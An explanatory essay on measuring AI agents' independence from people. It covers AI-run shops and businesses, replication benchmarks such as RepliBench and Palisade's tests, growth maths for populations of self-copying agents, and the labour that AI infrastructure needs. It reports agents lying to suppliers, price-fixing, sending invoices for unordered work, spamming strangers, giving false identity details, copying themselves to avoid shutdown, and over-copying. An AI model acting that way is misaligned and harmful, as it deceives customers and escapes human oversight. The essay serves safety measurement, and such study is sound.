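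In the second phase, Claudius got newer models, software for keeping track of customers, a second machine in San Francisco, and machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that the business became profitable and that loss-making weeks became rare. Because Anthropic changed so much at once, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Anthropic still sees a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. If an agent profits only while its customers choose not to exploit it, they are subsidizing it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated a similar agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

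Making a profit is much harder when a business has premises and employees. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI manager. By September both were still losing money, largely because of rent and wages, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026).

The café's manager, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and began with $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, while human baristas made the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after about a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and Mona had used up more than $16,000. Some of this went on setup, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and some canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still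 can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of them it took in no more than Mona's inference cost. On those days the ratio was 1 or lower, even without counting the cost of the coffee and the baristas.

The San Francisco shop shows how an agent's accounts can omit the cost of human supervision. Its AI manager, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written, and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that people then reviewed the decision and carried it out. A reminder takes a minute, but a lawyer's review of a dismissal could cost more than the shop earns in a day.

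### Starting a business from nothing

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published a test in which agents had to think of a business as well as run it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the set-up. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card, payment processing and web hosting. They couldn't send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. All 15 businesses on the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money:

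| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Revenue per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $0.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $0.09 |

Astra won because the test ranked models by profit and Astra spent the least. It read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. The last column (revenue divided by revenue plus losses) is a better measure of self-funding, and Fable ranks first on it. Fable sold same-day funeral programmes and energy-code reports for builders. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same average sale, Fable would have nearly broken even, taking in about $1,640 against spending of $1,710.

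These losses exclude inference, but another experiment allows a rough estimate of that cost. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the startup Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Together, the agents spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on inference, which is roughly $5.50 of inference per agent-hour. At that rate, inference would have cost each of Andon Labs' businesses about $430, on top of an average loss of $183. The two experiments used different models and scaffolds, so the real figure could be quite different.

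Bottleneck Labs' agents earned nothing apart from $5 that one of them paid itself, which a self-funding ratio has to exclude. Most of the agents also chose to sleep much of the time, in one case for over 40 hours straight. Starting with an existing product didn't help much. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a live iPhone app for 24 hours, gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

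Andon Labs' leaderboard also leaves out human help. Astra asked for help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. If staff had spent ten minutes on each request at $50 an hour, the help would have cost $175 in total and raised Astra's average loss from $89 to $124. Neon did some tasks itself that the other models sent to a person, so a measure that ignores human labour understates Neon's independence.

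### Paid freelance work

Freelancing needs no shop or stock, so it might be an easier way for an agent to cover its running costs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects were worth about $144,000 in total. People compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Agents have become far more capable since, so this figure is useful as a baseline but not as an estimate of what they can do now.

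The average project was worth about $600. At a 2.5% success rate, an agent that attempted every project would earn about $15 per attempt, assuming the projects it completed were of average value. If a client spent 20 minutes checking each result, at $50 an hour, checking would cost about $17 per attempt, so the ratio of earnings to costs would be below 1 even if inference were free. At a 50% success rate, the agent would earn $300 per attempt, and the cost of checking would be small by comparison.

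Such a benchmark still leaves out much of a freelancer's job. People found the clients, agreed the price and wrote the brief before the agent started. An agent would have to do this work itself or pay someone else to do it before the value of the finished projects could count as income in the self-funding ratio.

### What a profitable agent still gets from people

An agent with a ratio of 2 earns twice the running costs counted in the denominator, but it could still stop working if people withdrew something that the denominator leaves out.

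Starting capital is the easiest of these for an agent to stop depending on. Andon Labs' San Francisco shop began with $100,000, according to *World's first AI store manager*. A profitable agent can eventually repay that much, but someone has to risk the money first, and most of the agents in these trials would have lost it.

The agent also needs a person or company that can legally hold its accounts and sign its contracts. Andon Labs signed the lease for Mona's café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Sign-up forms caused trouble in the 15-business test. Neon twice entered an invented date of birth, Fable refused to make "a false statement about identity", and Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms on a business's behalf. Whoever lends an agent a legal identity pays almost nothing unless something goes wrong, but may then owe far more than the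 agent ever earned.

The accounts also leave out customers' trust. Someone who orders funeral programmes from an unfamiliar website relies on the card company to reverse the payment if the programmes never arrive. Some customers probably visit an AI-run shop out of curiosity, which won't last. In May, PYMNTS described business at the café as booming, but by November it was selling to a handful of people a day.

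Finally, an agent that runs on a company's model stops when the company closes the agent's account, however much money the agent has. An agent using a freely downloadable model could avoid this, but it would still need a cloud company or its own hardware, both of which depend on a physical supply chain.

### Income from lies and spam

One of Bottleneck Labs' agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for software audits they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices. But if the recipients had paid 5% of the total, the agent would have received about $618 without making an honest sale. With an average inference bill of $400, its ratio of income to inference cost would have been about 1.5.

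Whether to count income that customers didn't knowingly agree to pay depends on the question. A company that wants to leave an agent in charge of a shop should exclude it. A safety researcher who wants to know whether an agent could keep itself running against people's wishes should include it, because the agent could pay its cloud bills with stolen money. It makes sense to report two ratios, one with all income and one with only the income that customers knowingly agreed to pay. The test also has to last long enough to capture refunds, frozen accounts and fines, which could turn a ratio of 1.5 in the first week into a negative one by the end of the month.

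Separating the two kinds of income is harder when an honest business makes some dishonest deals. In one *Vending-Bench 2* run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it actually paid $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. If it then bought 2,000 sodas, the lie might have saved it $700. But honest bargaining might have gotten part of that discount, so the only good way to measure how much the lie saved is to rerun the test with an agent that doesn't lie. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the most, so a high score doesn't require dishonesty.

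An agent can earn money in harmful ways without lying to customers. In the version of the test where agents compete at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games. Customers knew the prices but paid more than they would have in a fair market. (Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its partners, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).) An agent's income from price-fixing therefore needs its own entry, or it will be counted as honest income.

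Strangers can also end up spending time cleaning up after agents. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 emails, including repeated offers of a CV-writing service to people who had posted on a forum for job seekers. If each email wasted ten seconds of someone's time, together they wasted nearly eight hours. At $50 an hour, that is about $390 of human labour, more than the seven agents spent on everything they bought.

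## Tests of whether an agent can copy itself and keep running

Safety researchers use the term "autonomous replication" for an agent obtaining resources, setting up working copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. If a profitable agent already had working copies on other machines, closing its account would not be enough to stop it, and people would have to find and stop each copy. A full test would withdraw almost every human input at once, and people might also try to shut the agent down.

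### METR's first tests

METR, which then went by the name ARC Evals, ran the first such tests in 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do four things:

- make money
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself
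- notice when a strategy fails and switch to another

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The definition doesn't require an agent to steal its own weights from its developer, because somebody else might already have leaked or stolen them.

METR gave 12 tasks to four agents, three based on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder ones included getting an open model to work on a rented server and making an agent restart after a crash. All four agents found the password, but they completed 9 of the 48 runs, and none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. In the restart task, one agent issued a command that would have shut it down if its real scaffold had been on the test machine.

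The tasks were deliberately easier than replication itself, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from being able to replicate. METR wanted to measure ability rather than willingness, so when an agent refused to continue, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go on. This happened ten times in one run of a fraud task.

### RepliBench

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a much larger set of tests. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks, with 86 individual tasks in total (the announcement also gives the number as 65). They cover four domains:

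| Domain | What the agent has to achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a controlled environment | Move them to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run copies | Open an account with a cloud company |
| Replicating onto compute | Get itself running on new systems | Set up a copy that can set up another copy |
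| Persistence | Keep its access and stay out of human control | Coordinate a network of machines |

AISI ran the tests in a closed environment, with simulated versions of services such as payment companies where possible. It scored them by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

AISI tested seven models and charted the results of the five strongest, which did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. The best model had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, or in 9 counting only the hardest version of each task. The models could use cloud companies' websites and handle cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But all the models failed the identity check that banks require,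 so an agent would probably have needed a human accomplice to open a bank account.

A pass@10 of 50% is a lenient threshold, because an agent that fails 93% of its attempts at a task can reach it. That is reasonable for a safety test, since an agent outside human control might get many tries. But the models sometimes reported finishing a task without doing anything, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so their scores may understate what they could do.

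AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still better at getting money and computing power than at the later stages. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in a row without anyone noticing. AISI had not announced newer scores on its blog by late October 2026.

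### From component scores to the whole

RepliBench tests each part of replication separately. Suppose that replication takes *n* steps, that every step is necessary, and that success at one step doesn't affect success at another. The chance of completing the whole sequence is then the product of the chances of completing each step:

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter about AI research, describes a 2026 research prototype of a self-sustaining AI worm that succeeded about 80%, 53% and 88% of the time at its three stages, or roughly 37% overall.

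Retries can raise the overall chance enormously. The table assumes 20 steps of equal difficulty:

| Success per try | Success within ten tries | All 20 steps, one try each | All 20 steps, up to ten tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0 | 0.02% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 98% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 12% | Over 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tries at each step completes the sequence 12% of the time if it gets one try per step, and almost always if it gets ten tries. With ten tries per step, raising the success rate per try from 10% to 20% makes the agent about 500 times as likely to complete the sequence. A fairly small improvement in an agent's components could therefore take it from almost no chance of replicating to a worrying one.

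An agent can't always try a step ten times, though. If it fails to open an account, it can try again, but a failed attempt to take protected weights could alert a security team. Suppose 19 steps allow ten tries each, with a 50% chance of success per try, and the last step allows a single try with a 10% chance. The agent then completes the sequence about 10% of the time, and nearly all of its failures happen at the last step.

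Retries also help less if the agent keeps making the same mistake. If it fails the same half of the steps every time, ten tries are no better than one. GPT-5's results were consistent across METR's repeated runs, which suggests that this is a real concern.

Failures at different steps may be related. If four steps each have a 50% success rate and are independent, the agent has about a 6% chance of completing all four. If success at every step instead depends only on one skill, which the agent has in half of its runs, the chance is 50%. Success at one step can also make another harder, for instance if an agent gets computing power quickly by doing something that attracts attention.

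However the steps depend on one another, the chance of completing all of them is at most the chance of completing the hardest one. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the chances of failing each step, or 0 if that result is negative. With four steps at 90% each, the overall chance is therefore between 60% and 90%. With 20 such steps, it is between 0 and 90%.

Because of the upper limit, RepliBench is better at ruling replication out than at proving it. An agent that can't do one necessary step can't replicate, however well it does at the other 19. But an agent with excellent scores on all 20 could still have a near-zero chance of replicating. AISI is similarly cautious, saying that models that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but models that can do them all might still fail.

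Ruling out replication still requires good evidence that the agent can't do the step and that the step is necessary. If an agent fails ten tries out of ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. The agent might also find a way around the step. The identity check, for instance, is much less of an obstacle to an agent that can pay in cryptocurrency. If an agent had three independent ways to get resources, each with a 30% chance of working, at least one would work 66% of the time.

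Combining the steps can also be difficult in itself. In a component test, people start the agent on each task from a clean state, but in a real attempt it starts each step from whatever it left behind in the last one. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found this problem in small models that might run on household devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. One model with 9 billion weights got itself or a similar model working on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested, which would be a very good score on a component test.

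### Testing the whole attempt

Having an agent attempt the whole process of copying itself avoids the need to guess how the components combine. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran tests of this kind for *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They reported that agents based on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had made separate working copies of themselves, and could also do so to avoid a shutdown or to start a chain of copies. In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), 11 of the 32 systems tested copied themselves.

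The Fudan agents already had access to their weights and to a computer that could run them, so they skipped most of what RepliBench tests. Their result is therefore consistent with AISI's finding, a few months later, that stronger models couldn't yet do every part of replication. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the agents technically fell short of METR's threshold, although they did copy their weights and scaffold and adapt to errors. An agent that can copy itself but can't get money or computing power still depends on people for both.

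Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran a more demanding test in 2026. Its agents had to break into another computer and start a working copy there. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports these success rates:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% |

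A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had managed about 5%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The Qwen models copied their own weights, but Claude and GPT can't access theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Claude's 81% therefore measures how well it could install another model, not whether it could get its own weights from Anthropic. The servers were also easier to break into than most because Palisade had deliberately given them weaknesses, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

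In Zhou and Freeman's study, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the tests were simplified, with some security steps removed. A test of the whole process can therefore overstate an agent's chances, as a component test can, because people have already removed some of the obstacles. Zhou and Freeman expected small models, if they kept improving at their past rate, to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

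### A score for copying, and two sets of levels

Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025), in *SOCK*, combine success with how well an agent copied itself. They gave eight models five tasks each, from copying a file to placing a copy in a neighbouring virtual computer. The models passed 26 of the 40 tasks, or 65%. Each task gets a score from 0 to 100:

R_task = 100 × *g* × *D* × *V* × *S* × *I* × e^(−*P*)

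Here *g* is 1 for a success and at most 0.5 for a failure. *D* rises with the number of generations of copies, *V* with speed, and *S* with how well the agent avoids detection. *I* combines ratings of the agent's reasoning, tool use and recovery from errors, and *P* penalizes heavy use of computing resources. The model's R-score is the geometric mean of its five task scores.

| Model | Tasks passed | R-score |
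|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 52.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 of 5 | 52.76 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 5 | 32.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 7.58 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but got the lowest score of all eight models, because it was slow and used too many resources on two of them. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one or two scores near zero bring down the whole result. That may be reasonable for measuring efficiency, but it is a poor guide to independence, because an agent that copies itself slowly and with too many resources has still copied itself.

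Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also doesn't fit the formula. A failed task earns at most half marks, and the tasks allow only one generation of copies. A model that fails three of the five tasks can therefore score at most about 51, even if it works instantly and uses no resources. Either the formula or the table must contain a mistake, so the R-scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

SOCK's separate levels for replication and persistence are more useful. Replication goes from 0, for copying a file, to 5, for managing copies across many systems. Persistence goes from 0, for a copy that stops when its parent stops, to 5, for one that is extremely hard to remove. The models reached level 2 on both scales, the highest level the tasks tested. Both scales are only ordinal, but separating them distinguishes an agent that makes many short-lived copies from one that makes a single copy that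 is very hard to remove.

### Copying without an instruction to copy

Most of these tests measure whether an agent can copy itself, since people tell it to make a copy or give it a task that obviously involves one. An agent that can copy itself may never try, so measuring its tendency to do so requires a situation in which it could copy itself but hasn't been told to.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put 21 models in charge of an online service running on a cluster of computers. In one situation, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The instructions didn't mention copying, although starting more copies was an obvious solution. Each model had ten trials in each situation.

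| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdowns: made a copy | Shutdowns: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 100% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues define the *overuse rate* as the share of trials in which a model made more copies than the job needed. Under overload, Qwen and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies in every trial, but Qwen made 66 over the ten trials and Claude made 20. A test that only recorded whether they made a copy would have given them the same score. When shutdowns threatened the service, Claude copied itself more than Qwen did, so neither model was more prone to copying in both situations. Llama 3.1 70B made no copies under the shutdown threat, although it was one of the two models that had copied themselves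 in the Fudan tests.

The study also has a combined risk score, which multiplies the share of trials in which the agent copied itself by the average of the overuse rate and a rescaled count of copies. The count includes copies the job required, so it doesn't measure only excess copies.

In a variation on the overload task, the instructions forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources. The share of trials in which o4-mini made a copy fell from 90% to 20%, while the share for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning only fell from 100% to 90%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all did, but their table shows that Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials. Adding a threat to shut the agent down raised o4-mini's rate from 20% to 30%. This is a difference of one trial out of ten and could easily be chance, but they interpret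 it as a worrying sign of self-preservation.

It's also doubtful how much of this behavior reflects a tendency to self-replicate. A human engineer would also start more copies of an overloaded service, and the agents in the shutdown situation had instructions to keep the service available. The closed models ran on their companies' computers throughout, so they didn't copy their weights. The results are better evidence of how carefully agents use resources than of whether survival is one of their goals. As of late 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

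The chance that an agent copies itself during an ordinary job is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If an agent with an 81% success rate does ten million jobs a day and tries in one out of every million, it will make about eight copies a day. Ten trials per situation are too few to detect a tendency that rare. Even an agent that tries in 5% of jobs would make no attempt in ten trials about 60% of the time.

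### How long the copies last

An agent hasn't become much more independent of people if its copy disappears after an hour. Persistence is easier to compare when measured as a length of time than as a level. If a copy has a constant 10% chance per day of being found, crashing or losing its machine, it will run for about ten days on average.

Whether a whole population of copies survives also depends on how quickly they make new ones. Let *b* be the number of working copies that each running copy makes per day, and *L* the average number of days a copy runs. If both stay constant, the number of copies made per copy lost is:

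C = *b* × *L*

Epidemiologists use a similar number for diseases, the average number of people each infected person infects. If C is above 1, the population tends to grow, and if it is below 1, the population dies out. The population doubles every ln 2 / (*b* − 1/*L*) days. If the result is negative, the population halves in that number of days instead.

| Copies made per day | Average running time | Copies made per copy lost | What happens to the population |
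|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 days | 0.5 | Halves every 14 days |
| 0.05 | 30 days | 1.5 | Doubles every 42 days |
| 0.2 | 10 days | 2 | Doubles every 7 days |
| 0.2 | 4 days | 0.8 | Halves every 14 days |

A high success rate in a copying test doesn't guarantee that C is above 1. An agent that succeeds 81% of the time but gets only one attempt before somebody shuts it down makes 0.81 copies per copy lost, so its population shrinks. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time but gets 30 attempts makes 1.5, so its population grows. Tests that report only the success rate per attempt leave out the number of attempts an agent gets, which depends mostly on how quickly people find it.

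Palisade's experiment included a chain of copies across computers in four countries. After a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B completed three stages in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per stage. Palisade then stopped the chain while the last copy was still working. If every copy made another at that pace and none were lost, one copy would become more than 100 million in a day. This won't happen, because few computers have both the right hardware and weaknesses this easy to exploit. Zhou and Freeman expect that copies on household devices might take days to double in number.

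Calculating C from a doubling time also requires knowing how long copies run on average. Suppose a population doubles every five days. If the average running time is 10 days, C is 2.4, but if it is 100 days, C is about 15. To stop the growth, people would have to cut the average to about 4 days in the first case and 7 in the second. Zhou and Freeman warn that this could be difficult because the copies can't be switched off from one central point.

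A population can also die out by luck when C is above 1. If C is 2 and copies are made and lost at random, a population that starts with one copy has a 50% chance of dying out, while one that starts with ten has about a 0.1% chance. Growth also can't continue forever, because the copies run out of suitable machines. If C is 2 when every vulnerable device is available, it falls to 1 once half of them are repaired or occupied, assuming that copies search for new devices at random.

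Reports of C must therefore state the level of human resistance. An agent might have a C of 3 when nobody is looking for it and 0.3 when cloud companies and device owners are removing copies. The first number measures whether the agent can keep going without people's help, and the second whether it can keep going while people try to stop it.

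## How many people an AI population would still need

A population of AI copies can grow quickly and still rely on people for almost everything. People have to run the power station that supplies a rented server, cool the building and replace broken parts. If those people stopped working permanently, the copies would stop running once the power failed.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a milestone at which AI systems would no longer need people. Self-sufficient AI consists of AI systems and enough supporting mines, factories, power plants and robots for the AIs to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

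The AIs would first need robots to keep the power on and to maintain the grid, the chips and the buildings. The AI population could grow for a while by making its software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same chips. After that, Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, the AIs might have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

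Ability alone wouldn't be enough for an AI population to survive without people. An AI might know how to run every power plant in the world, but if people had never let it run them, the robots it needed might not exist when the people died. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work soon after AI can do it, so she thinks the gap between ability and deployment would be short. She also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

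Safety researchers care about self-sufficiency because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. This protection is limited because AIs could take control while still relying on people for physical work. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models another effect of dependence. In the model, AIs that share the same technology can all fail at once, and people help to restore them. If people mostly restore the AIs that have helped them, natural selection can favour helpful AIs. This advantage shrinks as AIs learn to restore themselves, and eventually disappears even if people always choose correctly which AIs to restore. This is only a model, but it suggests measuring how many people an AI population needs after a major failure as well as during normal operation.

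### People per gigawatt, and days until failure

The simplest continuous measure is the number of people needed per unit of AI capacity, for instance per gigawatt of data centres. Some of those people are needed however small the AI population is, because even one chip factory needs a whole supply chain. If *F* is that fixed number, *c* is the number of extra people per gigawatt and *K* is the number of gigawatts, the total is:

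N = *F* + *cK*

Suppose *F* is 5 million and *c* is 100,000. An AI population using 50 gigawatts needs 10 million people, or 200,000 per gigawatt. At 500 gigawatts it needs 55 million, or 110,000 per gigawatt. The number per gigawatt almost halves without any new automation, although the AIs rely on over five times as many people. A company that wants to save labour would care about the number per gigawatt, but Cotra cares more about the total, because an AI that needs only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers.

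Another measure is how long the AIs would last after people withdrew. Suppose that, without people, power plants run for a week, cooling systems run for a month, and a tenth of the remaining servers fail each year. The AIs would last a week. Robots that could run the power plants would extend this to a month, and robots that could also maintain the cooling would leave half the servers working after about six and a half years. A self-sufficient population would last indefinitely. The time until failure is also the time the AIs would have to replace the missing people, so a large stock of spare chips could matter a lot.

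### Removing people from one sector

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring how much output a sector of the economy would lose if people could no longer work in it. This is a withdrawal test for a whole sector. She argues that the loss has always been 100% in every major sector. A modern farm has far better machines than a medieval one, but without people those machines would sit idle.

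Cotra defines three stages after that. At *adequacy*, machines can produce at least a little without people. At *parity*, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy, in the sense that computers alone win more games per dollar than teams of computers and people.

To illustrate these stages, suppose people and AI-run machines together grow 100 tonnes of wheat in a farming region, and people working by hand could grow 8 tonnes. Removing the machines would reduce the harvest by 92%.

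| Stage | Wheat grown without people | Loss from removing people |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 tonnes | 100% |
| Adequacy | 1 tonne | 99% |
| Parity | 9 tonnes | 91% |
| Supremacy | 102 tonnes | −2%, a gain |

Parity comes very early here, when removing people would still ruin the harvest. People and machines need each other, so the two losses can add up to far more than 100%. In a research laboratory where people would keep 70% of their output without AI, parity would come only when the AIs could produce more than 70% alone. The loss from removing people is therefore easier to compare between sectors than the stage is. Cotra's own definition of full automation of AI research uses this loss, requiring that progress at the leading company would slow by less than 25% if it fired all its technical staff.

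The result of the test also depends on which other sectors still have human workers. The farm might reach supremacy while people elsewhere made its fuel and spare parts, but it would stop running soon after those people stopped working.

Cotra applies her stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from power plants to the companies that make equipment for chip factories. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely manage it. She guesses that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy a year after that. Adequacy in AI production, which is roughly bare self-sufficiency, would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

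### What a factory can't make for itself

Engineers faced a similar problem when they asked whether a factory could build a copy of itself. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon that a team designed in a 1980 summer study. The team used *closure* to mean a system's ability to supply everything it needs, and divided it into closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that makes all its own parts while taking instructions from operators on Earth has closure of matter but not of information.

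Earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90–96% closure was possible for some products. The remaining 4–10% consisted of "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. The Tukey ratio measures this dependence as the mass of supplies from outside divided by the mass of everything the system needs to replicate. It would be 0.04 for a factory with 96% closure and zero for one with full closure.

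One reason the last few per cent are so hard is that some materials are rare. The amount of lunar soil a factory has to process to get enough of an element for one kilogram of machinery is:

R = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the share of it that the factory extracts from the soil, which NASA assumed to be 93%. Suppose a machine is 60% iron and 0.1% copper. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, so the iron for a kilogram of machine takes about 5 kilograms of soil. But the soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so the gram of copper in that kilogram takes about 75 kilograms of soil. If everything else is as easy to get as the iron, the factory has to process 15 times as much soil to go from 99.9% closure to 100%.

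NASA found the same pattern in three possible mixes of elements. All three passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for the lunar factory's own 18 elements, but 2,984 for the 84 elements that US industry used. Avoiding rare materials can therefore greatly reduce the soil needed for full closure. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, a 2025 paper, similarly concludes that closure favours simple designs made from common minerals.

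Another difficulty is that making a part may take a new machine, which has new parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the work of the NASA study, explain that this process ends only if each part requires fewer than one new part on average. If a factory starts with *n* parts and each requires *m* new ones, the total is:

*n* + *nm* + *nm*² + … = *n* / (1 − *m*)

A factory with 1,000 kinds of parts ends up with 2,000 kinds if *m* is 0.5, and with 100,000 if *m* is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the number of kinds grows without limit. Computer chips are tiny but take heavy, complicated equipment to make, so *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes bringing circuitry and laser optics from Earth, even though a probe could in theory make everything itself.

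*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan for a lunar industry that leaves chip-making until last. The first machines would build cruder ones than themselves, and later generations would catch up with industry on Earth. The third generation would make 90% of its electronics, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. The plan can't stop at 99%, because imports would grow as fast as the industry. An industry that adds 100 tonnes of equipment in its first year, doubles that amount every year and imports 1% of it would import 1 tonne in the first year and 1,024 tonnes in the eleventh.

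Closure by mass is a poor measure of independence on its own. An AI population that made everything except its chips might have a closure of 99.9%, but it would still die out as the chips failed, so it makes sense to report the time until failure alongside the percentage.

The world economy already makes all of its own machines, but NASA noted that this self-sufficiency includes the people who run them. For an AI population that took over existing factories, people would be the "vitamin part", meaning the part it could not make and would have to get from outside. Factory designers have long tried to reduce the number of people they need. Freitas and Zachary describe a Japanese plan from the 1970s for a factory in which ten people would replace about 750. Researchers called this "unmanned manufacturing", though it still required about 1.3% of the original workforce.

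### Robot bodies and robot brains

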